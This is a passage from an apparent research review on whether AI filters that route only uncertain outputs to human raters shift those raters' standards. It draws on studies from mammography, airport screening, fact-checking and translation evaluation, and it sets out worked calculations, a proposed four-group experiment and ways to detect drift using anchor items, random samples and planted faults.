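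In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers while recalling only about 8% more women, and false alarms did not rise significantly. If the radiologists had just become more lenient about what to recall, there would have been many more false alarms. But they also saw the AI's marks on the higher-scoring mammograms, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks.

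Arbitration, in which other readers check a first reader's flags, can hide a shift in that reader's standard if the arbiters keep their old standard and dismiss the extra flags. Arbiters who have been reading the same stream of cases may dismiss few of the extra flags. In the Swedish experiment, the radiologists flagged 444 of the 758 mammograms without AI, and discussions among members of the same group of three removed only 13 of those flags.

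### Telling people that the AI has deferred

The information a filter gives people can also affect their judgments. Researchers say an AI "defers" or "abstains" when it leaves a decision to a person. Developers often estimate how well deferral will work by combining the AI's answers with answers people gave earlier. This method assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would any other.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An AI had deferred on every photograph, but the participants didn't know it had deferred on all of them. With each photograph, they saw a message that the AI had deferred, a message with the AI's guess, both messages or neither.

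People judged the photographs correctly 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, although they didn't measure how long people took. Seeing the AI's guess made people less accurate overall. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and on those its guess lowered people's accuracy by almost 9 percentage points.

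On a broader set of photographs from the same project, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. The deferred photographs were much harder, often with distant or hidden animals, and different people judged them, so the gap between 96% and 58% doesn't show that working on deferred cases made people less accurate. Because every participant saw only deferred photographs, the experiment measures the effect of the messages but not the effect of seeing only deferred photographs.

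A message about deferral can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), or none of them. The clinicians decided whether to treat each condition.

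Each clinician first judged three patients without AI. For six more patients, one group saw the AI's prediction for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was withheld from the second group.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
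|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still shown drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference properly.

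The clinicians don't seem to have simply required more evidence before treating. If they had, unneeded treatments should have fallen from 40% to about 29%, but they stayed at about 40%. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

The two experiments differ in a way that could explain their opposite results. The people looking at photographs had one question to answer, so a deferral indicated only that the question was hard. The clinicians saw the AI give an answer on some conditions and none on others. An AI rater that marks an answer's factual errors but defers on whether the answer is harmful could likewise lead people to overlook harm. If a person sees only deferred answers, the deferral message might instead lose its effect, because it applies to every answer.

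### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

The study closest to our chatbot rater's situation is *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind split fact-checking between an AI and people. Specially trained raters established whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. An AI rater that could search the web then checked each sentence up to 50 times. The AI's confidence was the share of valid checks that reached the most common verdict.

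The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority vote. Using the human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

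The 89.3% comes from raters who judged the full, unfiltered set of sentences. The researchers picked out their votes on the 280 hard sentences afterwards. In a second round, raters saw only the 611 sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or less, which included the same 280. In a third round, raters again judged the full set. The table shows how accurate unassisted raters were on the 280 hard sentences.

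| Round | Sentences in the stream | Individual average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | – | 71.3% |
| Second | 611 low-confidence ones | 67.3% | – |
| Third | All 1,918 | 74.1% | – |

It is tempting to compare the 71.3% with the 67.3% and conclude that the filtered stream made raters worse. But a majority vote is usually more accurate than the individuals behind it, so the two figures measure different things. (A figure caption gives the second-round average as 69.3%, while the appendix and its statistical tests use 67.3%.)

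The second- and third-round figures are directly comparable because both are individual averages on the same sentences. Raters did 6.8 points better on the hard sentences in the third round, when these were part of the full set (4.8 points if the caption is right), but by then they had also had more practice. Individual accuracy on the full set rose 7.6 points between the first and third rounds, from 75.1% to 82.7%, with no change in the stream, so practice could explain the whole difference.

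However, a rough estimate puts average individual accuracy on the hard sentences slightly lower in the first round than in the second. Majority voting added 5.5 points on the full set in the first round, and 9.4 points on the hard sentences in a later experiment. If it added a similar amount on the hard sentences in the first round, individuals averaged between about 62% and 66% on them. So there is no sign of a large loss of accuracy in the filtered stream, but a loss or gain of a few points is still possible.

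Accuracy is also a poor measure of a shifted criterion. In the first section's example, a rater who demanded more evidence missed almost twice as many faults. If half of the sentences she judged were false, her accuracy would fall only from 84% to 81%. Researchers would need to compare errors on true and false sentences separately to detect such a shift.

The raters in the second round also judged only about 36 sentences each, in sessions totalling one to three hours. We can learn little from the experiment about someone who spends months on such a stream.

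### What assistance adds

Jain and colleagues also used the second round to test nine kinds of AI assistance, each with a separate group of raters. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy on the hard sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other kind made a statistically significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Because the filter had selected sentences on which the AI was often wrong, the two effects largely cancelled out.

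The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations shown, so they could take majority votes. With these votes on the 280 hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. These raters had worked on a filtered stream, so any effect it had on them within a few hours didn't prevent a useful result.

However, the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% can't all be credited to the quotations. The experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, and many raters therefore had more practice than those in the first round. In the third round, unassisted raters reached 90.3% after routing and those who saw the quotations reached 90.5%, so practice may account for about half of the earlier gain. In that round, showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

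Offering a bonus for accuracy made little difference. In the second round, one group could double its hourly pay by getting at least 80% of its answers right. Its accuracy on the hard sentences was 68.9%, not significantly better than the 67.3% of the group without a bonus. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people struggled with these sentences.

### A follow-up on other tasks

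The gain from routing was much smaller in a 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used questions that tested expert knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, the AI model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

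Routing can help only where people are right and the AI is wrong, which was true of 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A filter based on confidence would often send people questions that they couldn't answer either, while keeping some of the AI's mistakes from them.

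Both studies used AI models that are now well behind the best ones. People might outperform a stronger AI rater on fewer cases, but those cases would be easier to find if the rater estimated its own confidence more accurately.

The follow-up provides even less evidence about the stream than the original study. Unassisted raters answered questions from the full set, while only raters with AI help worked on a separate set where the AI's confidence was low. On the 122 test questions from that separate set, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time when they saw the AI's two most likely answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to people adopting correct suggestions. This is plausible because accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI's main answer was right and by only 5 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. But the two groups differed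 in both the help they received and the other questions they saw, so we can't tell how much of the 10-point improvement came from each difference.

### Which designs isolate the stream?

The studies compare different things, and several of the comparisons leave the stream unchanged:

| Study | Did the stream change? | What else changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, without AI | Yes | The radiologists, the patient information and the consequences of a recall |
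| MASAI | Yes, through sorting | The number of readers and the AI marks they saw |
| Bondi and colleagues | No | The message about the AI |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No | The AI information, and the order of the cases |
| Jain and colleagues, second and third rounds | Yes | The raters' practice |
| Xu and colleagues, with and without help | Yes | The AI assistance |

None of these comparisons isolates the stream's effect. Roegiest and Cormack's document-rating experiment came closer because only the surrounding documents differed, but it didn't show whether a stream of uncertain documents affects people differently from a random one.

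Jain and colleagues' second round needed only one more group to make such a comparison. They had divided their raters into ten separate groups, all of which worked on the low-confidence sentences. An eleventh group, judging the full set without help during the same days, would have shown how the stream affected answers to the 280 hard sentences. The main obstacle is the number of judgments required. The hard sentences make up 46% of the filtered stream but only 15% of the full set, so the extra group would have needed to make about three times as many judgments to provide the same number on those sentences.

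## What biases should a filtered feedback pipeline expect?

Predictions for a real project have to combine findings from other tasks. An invented pipeline shows where these findings agree and where they conflict.

### An invented pipeline

A chatbot writes 10,000 answers whose quality ranges from 0 to 100. The 500 answers (5%) below 50 count as faulty. An AI rater decides 85% of the answers, rejecting the 125 below 40 and accepting the 8,375 above 80. People get the other 1,500, which are evenly spread from 40 to 80, so 375 of them (25%) are faulty. In the set people see, the filter has made faulty answers five times as common and cut the quality range from 100 points to 40.

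If people rate each answer from 1 to 7 and compare it only with others in their stream, range-frequency theory (with range and rank weighted equally) predicts these ratings:

| Quality of the answer | Rating in the full stream | Rating in the filtered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (mildly faulty) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 50 (at the cut-off) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 70 (sound but unremarkable) | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The borderline answer's rating barely moves because two changes nearly cancel out. Removing the worst answers puts it closer to the bottom of the range, but removing the thousands of excellent ones means it ranks above 25% of the stream instead of 5%. The unremarkable answer gains two points because it ranks above 75% of the stream instead of about 13%.

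If people instead say whether each answer is faulty, the prediction depends on whether they get feedback. A rater who learns whether she was right can adjust to how common faults are. The table assumes that she has a d′ of 2 and uses the criterion that produces the fewest errors. The rater without feedback starts with her criterion halfway between the averages for sound and faulty answers, and flags 19% of the full stream. With that criterion she would flag 33% of the filtered stream, so she becomes more tolerant until she flags 19% again. Lyu and colleagues suggested this kind of adjustment to explain their colour experiments.

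| Rater and standard | Faults flagged (of 375) | Sound answers flagged (of 1,125) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, standard from the full stream | 119 | 8 |
| Feedback, after adjusting | 253 | 68 |
| No feedback, standard from the full stream | 315 | 179 |
| No feedback, after adjusting | 236 | 53 |

The filter leads one rater to report far more faults and the other to report far fewer. Their totals end up similar, so a developer who looked only at labels from after the change would not see that the raters had moved in opposite directions.

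These totals are probably too high, because d′ would be lower for harder answers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At that rate, people would catch about 94 to 125 of the 375 faults.

Range-frequency theory instead predicts that the boundary for "faulty" of the rater without feedback would be 51, almost where it started. But if the AI rater left the 125 worst answers in her stream, her boundary would drop to 38, and she would call 7% of the answers faulty although 31% were faulty. Without feedback, a rater's judgments may therefore depend heavily on whether the filter removes the worst answers as well as the best.

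### Feedback from test items

Raters often get feedback only on test items with known answers, and the mix of these items may affect their criterion. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Participants looked for blast cells, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images were test items with feedback, and blast cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of these.

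When the test items were balanced, people missed fewer blast cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms. Balanced test items also raised the overall share of blast cells people saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who changes the test items when introducing a filter could easily mistake the effect of the new items for the effect of the filter.

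### Predictions for each filter and response format

The next table gives the expected change in how a rater judges the same output. The brackets show the level of confidence in the direction of that change. High confidence means experiments with several kinds of material agree, and low confidence means the prediction is based mostly on theory.

| Response format | Removes the clearly good | Removes the clearly bad | Removes both | Keeps only close pairs |
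|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating, no feedback | Higher (medium) | Lower (high) | Ratings further apart (medium) | No change (medium) |
| Absolute rating, feedback | Slightly higher (low) | Slightly lower (low) | Ratings slightly further apart (low) | No change (medium) |
| Fault or no fault, no feedback | Fewer faults reported (medium) | More faults reported (medium) | Depends on range and prevalence (low) | No change (medium) |
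| Fault or no fault, feedback | More faults reported (high) | Fewer faults reported (high) | More if faults become commoner, fewer if rarer (medium) | No change (medium) |
| Strength rating, with or without feedback | Slightly stronger (low) | Slightly stronger (low) | Stronger (low) | Much stronger (medium) |
| Forced choice, with or without feedback | Usually the same winner (medium) | Usually the same winner (medium) | Usually the same winner (medium) | Usually the same winner (medium) |

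The last column applies if the full range of quality remains after filtering. Even then, a rater's existing biases would have more influence over forced choices between outputs of similar quality.

A study of synthetic speech supports the prediction that removing bad outputs lowers the ratings of the rest. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems, that listeners had rated together in an earlier test. New listeners heard only the top 50%, 25%, 12% or 6%. In the narrowest test, the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points lower on a 5-point scale than it had in the earlier test. No system gained more than 0.15 points in any of the tests.

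The researchers had picked systems with high earlier scores, so some decline would be regression to the mean. But each earlier score averaged about 300 ratings, so luck could have had little effect on it. The listeners also kept some absolute standard, since they still gave more high scores than low ones. The main weakness is that different people took the original and new tests, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

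*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect among professional translators. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points out of 100. The scale included written descriptions of five quality levels, which may have reduced the effect. However, every translator saw all the translations of a document across several screens, so the experiment measured the influence of neighbouring translations, not of a filtered stream.

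### How the predictions change over time

As the chatbot improves, the shifts predicted for both raters when the filter was introduced can reverse. Suppose the chatbot's fault rate falls from 5% to 1% and people see a fifth as many faults as before. They then see 75 faulty answers and 1,125 sound ones, so the prevalence of faults drops from 25% to about 6%. The rater with feedback would catch 36% of the faults instead of 67%, while the rater without feedback would tend to start flagging milder problems.

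Improvements to the AI rater would also narrow the stream. If people saw only answers from 45 to 65, prevalence could stay at 25%, but range-frequency theory predicts that small differences would look larger. The ratings of answers at 50 and 60 would differ by 0.4 points in the full stream, 1.5 in the first filtered stream and 3 in the narrower one.

Better technology can narrow the range without a deliberate filter. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 out of 5 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. The tests differed in many ways, but the scores may have fallen because listeners were comparing it with better systems.

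Machine translation researchers have already adopted a filter that could have this effect. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) describes a method that gives the leading systems more of the human evaluation as results come in. The organizers of WMT, an annual translation competition, used dynamic sampling in 2026. The paper warns that annotators who see better and better translations may recalibrate, but didn't test this.

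The competition's data might allow a first check. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the released data contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, and that 19.2% of the combinations of text segment and system have more than one annotation. Comparing early and late judgments of the same translation could reveal a change, but the cause would be hard to identify without a group working on an unfiltered stream.

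### When shifted labels shape the next stream

Developers can use the labels from a filtered stream to retrain the reward model and the AI rater. The retrained rater then selects which comparisons people see next, so a shift in people's standards can affect the stream that caused it.

Models learn such shifts. Epping and colleagues combined nine judgments per image and trained image classifiers on the results. When 20% of the test items showed blast cells, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blast cells, and classifiers trained on them missed 24%. The classifiers therefore reproduced most of the bias without amplifying it.

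Adding more raters may not help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people knew that only 10% of images showed blast cells, and they missed 51% of those images. Majority votes of seven people missed slightly more, because majority voting increases errors when most individuals are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that training a language model for higher scores can amplify a shift that remains after ratings are averaged.

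Whether the loop settles down depends partly on where the "correct" answers come from. Suppose a developer gives feedback based on the team's own earlier labels. The raters first learn the true prevalence, 25%, and set the criterion that minimizes errors. In each later round, they take the share of answers they flagged in the previous round as the new prevalence. The table shows the result for easier and harder cases:

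| Round | Answers flagged, d′ = 2 | Faults caught, d′ = 2 | Answers flagged, d′ = 1 | Faults caught, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 67% | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 20% | 64% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 19% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Eventually | 18% | 59% | 0% | 0% |

Raters with a d′ of 2 settle on a standard that is somewhat too tolerant, but with a d′ of 1 the error grows until they flag almost nothing. Real people adjust less than they do in the formula, so any collapse would probably be slower. But an improving AI rater leaves people with harder cases, which lowers d′ and could make a stable loop unstable. If independent experts provided the answers, the learned prevalence would stay at 25% and neither column would change after round 1.

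*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) also found that some simulated recommendation systems settled at an unbiased state and others at a biased one. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound with each generation of models, but this depends on how much of the error carries over. If each generation adds a 2-point error and carries over half of the previous total, the error levels off at 4 points. If it carries over 90%, the error levels off at 20 points, and if it carries over everything, the error keeps growing.

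An error in the AI rater can also outlast the shift that caused it. If people become too tolerant, the retrained AI rater may learn to accept mild faults with confidence. People then stop seeing those faults, so they can't correct the AI rater even if their standards recover. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem where only recommended items receive feedback. Training on this feedback makes the data less representative, and testing on it reinforces the bias in the evaluation.

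Having people review some of the cases the AI rater settles should weaken the loop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people see ordinary, flagged and borderline cases, since reviewing only disagreements misses the errors that automated components share. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar practice in a live system. Each week, people label about 300 machine-written explanations, including ones the AI judge accepted and ones it dropped, and these labels go into the data for retuning the judge.

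That system allows its AI judge a wider margin of error when people disagree more, so that the judge isn't penalized on cases that are also hard for people. But if people disagreed more because their standards had drifted, the wider margin could hide an error in the judge. During a large online test, the judge stayed within its margin and needed no retuning.

Another approach is to adjust to the drift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained a system to send fewer cases to an expert whose recent accuracy had dropped. It outperformed systems that assumed experts don't change, but the experts in these tests were simulated. The method also requires knowing which of the expert's answers were correct, so comparing them with the answers of colleagues who had drifted in the same way would not reveal the drift.

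### Other causes of the same pattern

Several other changes can look like an effect of the stream:

- **Fatigue.** Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Filtered work may be more tiring because it takes longer. In *dopanim* (2024), a study of animal photographs, images chosen for a model's uncertainty took people almost a second longer to label. Fatigue should build up within a day and ease after rest, while a shifted standard could still be there the next morning.
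- **Learning.** Raters may improve with practice, as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) advises researchers to include the number of items already judged in their analysis, to account for both learning and fatigue.
- **New instructions.** Developers may rewrite the guidelines when they introduce a filter. This would probably cause a sudden change on a known date.
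- **Knowing that an AI was involved.** A message that the AI deferred can change people's answers, as earlier experiments showed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI's draft labels tended slightly to leave errors uncorrected to save work, and those who liked AI more left more errors.
- **Changes in the team.** Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters from one dataset reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If a filter leads some raters to quit, the team's labels could change even if no individual does.

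### An experiment that could settle the question

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to full or filtered streams of AI outputs and compares their judgments of the same outputs. Such an experiment would need four groups:

| Group | Stream | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | None |
| 2 | Full | Regular, from independent experts |
| 3 | Filtered | None |
| 4 | Filtered | Regular, from independent experts |

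Everyone would spend a week on the full stream, and then two of the groups would switch to the filtered stream for a month. Raters would score each answer from 0 to 100 and say whether it was faulty. Everyone would get the same instructions and pay, and nobody would know that an AI had selected some of the answers. The groups would work the same daily hours rather than judge the same number of answers, because filtered answers may take longer to judge.

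Every rater would judge the same 40 anchor items, mixed in with ordinary work, before the switch and again at the end of the month. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes a similar use of shared items to compare evaluators' standards. The anchors should be borderline answers, because excellent or terrible ones would restore part of the range that the filter removed. The anchors should appear early in the day to limit the effect of fatigue, and raters should get no feedback on them.

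The number of raters needed depends on how consistent people are. In *Contrastive ESA*, translators who scored the same translation twice, with one translation on screen at a time, gave scores that differed by 9.7 points on average. If their errors follow a bell curve, the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 8.6 points. Suppose individuals' true shifts also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a rater who scores 40 anchors twice, the standard deviation of the change in her average is then:

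SD = √(5² + 2 × 8.6² / 40) ≈ 5.4

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 50 raters per group, or 200 in total. Detecting a 0.5-point shift, like the one in the translation experiment, would take about 1,800 per group. For the yes-or-no answers, if individuals' true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 50 raters per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in how often people flag the anchors.

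With scores from the week on the full stream, the experiment needs far fewer raters. Different translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. If most of that difference reflects how lenient each translator is overall, an experiment without the earlier scores could need more than 400 raters per group to detect the same 3-point shift.

If the invented pipeline supplied the streams, the filtered group with feedback should flag more of the anchors than the full-stream group with feedback, while the filtered group without feedback should flag fewer than the full-stream group without it. If the filtered group without feedback hardly changed, that would instead support range-frequency theory's prediction for a filter that removes both extremes. Returning everyone to the full stream for two weeks and then repeating the anchors would show whether any shift wears off.

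## How can the shift be detected and reduced?

A four-group experiment would measure the effect of a filter once. A developer who already runs a filter needs checks that take less work and can run all the time. The two most useful are anchor items and a random share of unfiltered outputs.

### Anchor items and random shares

A developer can keep repeating anchor items, like those in the proposed experiment, for as long as the filter runs. The developer doesn't need to know the correct verdicts on these items. If a rater flagged 12 of 40 borderline answers in March and 22 of the same 40 in June, her standard has probably moved. Raters are less likely to recognize the items if the pool is large and the gaps between showings are long.

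Ordinary quality checks can miss such changes. Mou and colleagues found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

A random share is a random sample of all outputs, including those the AI rater has already settled, so it lets people catch some of the rater's confident mistakes. Suppose people in the last section's invented pipeline also get a random 5% of the 10,000 answers. About 75 of these 500 would have reached them anyway, so the share adds about 425 answers to their 1,500, or 28% more work. About 419 of the added answers are good ones that the AI rater accepted, and about six are bad ones that it rejected.

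The random share also restores part of the missing range. By the range-frequency calculation, the filter raised the rating of an unremarkable answer from 3.5 to 5.5. Mixing in the random share would lower it to 4.9, undoing about a third of the shift. If every rater gets her own random share, the developer can also compare raters on similar material. But the share can't replace anchors, because its contents change as the chatbot improves.

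### When agreement stays flat

For anchors with trusted answers, the developer can calculate sensitivity and criterion separately for each rater and period:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, and c is measured from the halfway point, as before. Suppose a rater judges 100 faulty and 100 sound anchors in each of two periods:

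| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty anchors flagged | 93 | 69 |
| Sound anchors flagged | 31 | 7 |
| Agreement with the trusted answers | 81% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.5 |

She now misses 31 faults instead of 7, but her false alarms fell by the same amount, so her agreement with the trusted answers hasn't changed. A developer who tracked only agreement would not notice the shift.

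These estimates need a lot of data. With 20 faulty and 20 sound anchors per period, the standard error of a change in one rater's c is about 0.35, so a shift half as large as the one in the table would usually go undetected. The standard error of the average change across 50 raters is only about 0.05, so anchors can reveal a team's drift much sooner than an individual's.

Someone also has to gather and analyse the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

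### Bursts of frequent targets

A developer who finds that the criterion has moved can try to move it back by giving people short runs of cases in which targets are common, with feedback after each one. This method is more promising than warnings or small payments, which did little in Levari's experiments.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the first test, which Wolfe's laboratory published in 2007. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted the search. In each burst, half the bags contained a target and people were told whether they had been right. They then missed no larger a share of the targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. However, they raised more false alarms, and their d′, which measures how well they could tell bags with a target from bags without one, stayed about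 the same. The bursts therefore changed their criterion, meaning how readily they reported a target, but not their ability to tell the bags apart.

The laboratory repeated the test in 2013 with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, as part of their final evaluation. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got full feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth block. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first three. According to Chen and Howe, the screeners' criterion became more lenient and their d′ rose. A similar study of specialists who read cervical cancer tests had the same result.

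The airport study shows that bursts can work on trained people doing a realistic version of their job. But the fifth block came last, so practice may explain part of the rise in d′. The test also ended too soon to show whether the benefit would last a week at a checkpoint.

The extra targets may also have to resemble the rare ones. In the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Likewise, showing raters a burst of factual errors might do little to help them spot the rare output that contains instructions for making a weapon.

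### How long the effect of feedback lasts

The effect of a burst can last for days, suggests a much larger study than that of Chen and Howe, who believed that it wears off within a few dozen cases. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe used a phone app on which people compete to label medical images. Over six days, 803 people made 311,842 judgments, in blocks of 80 images, about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of a block, and people got feedback either after every image or not at all.

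Wolfe examined 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks, leaving out those in which people might have been guessing. After a block with feedback, people were stricter about calling a lesion a melanoma in their next block if the earlier one had few melanomas, and more lenient if it had many. These shifts were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

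The shift was as large in the last 40 images of the second block as in the first 40. It also appeared when the blocks were more than two hours apart, and it was no smaller when they were a day or more apart. Medical students, who were the best at the task, showed the same pattern as everyone else. Wolfe concludes that feedback works more like teaching than like a temporary adaptation.

A rater's training could therefore affect her standard after the feedback stops. However, both blocks used the same task, and 80 images is a short test compared with months of rating. Participants also chose how many blocks to do, and only one participant was a dermatologist.

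Training with too many targets can make people report targets that aren't there. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (*The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, 2013) trained students on simulated luggage in which 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags contained a weapon, then tested all of them on luggage in which 20% did. When the test used weapons the students hadn't seen before, the groups' false alarm rates were 42%, 19% and 2%, respectively. In a further study, all groups saw the same number of weapons in training, but the 100% group still raised too many false alarms and did not find more weapons.

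Feedback also seems better at correcting a criterion than at improving judgment. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, asked people whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. Feedback reduced people's bias towards one answer but did not change their sensitivity in either a one-day experiment with 443 people or a seven-day one with 75. Raters might learn more from feedback that explains why an answer was wrong.

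The mix of cases that people get feedback on is crucial, as with Epping's test items. In fake-ID checks, feedback on an unbalanced stream of IDs shifted people's criterion, so *When experience does not promote expertise* advises against using such feedback to reduce missed fakes. *You shall not pass* points out that everyday feedback is lopsided too. A screener who rejects a genuine ID soon finds out, because its owner can produce other proof, but she may never learn that she accepted a fake. A rater who hears only about successful appeals against her flags is in a similar position and would probably learn to flag less.

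### Inserting known cases

A developer can scatter known cases through the stream instead of using separate bursts. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system shows her whether the threat was one of the stored images.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The inserted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. A screener's hit rate on these threats helped predict whether she would catch people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests. An earlier American study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

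About 100 insertions per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the insertions were hard enough for the average hit rate to stay below 90%. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.7, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 answers with planted faults, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. Buser and colleagues cite 0.8 as the minimum for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. A rater who judges 100 answers a day, three of them with planted faults, would need almost three months of working days to reach 170.

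The airport's system recorded hits and misses but not false alarms, so it couldn't separate a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity, and a screener could raise her score by pressing the button more often. Some systems instead insert stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms. Tests that plant faults in AI outputs likewise need to include outputs known to be sound.

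Planted faults also have to look natural. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with artificially inserted threats and judged 34% to contain visible artefacts or an unrealistic scene. Screeners might then learn to look for artefacts instead of threats. Raters of AI outputs could similarly learn to recognize the style of the model that wrote the planted faults.

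Chen and Howe tested a much higher proportion of known cases. Students looked for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. In one condition, two people read each ordinary image. In the other, one person read it, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a T, which raised the share of all images with a T to 44%. The students knew about the extra images and got feedback only on those.

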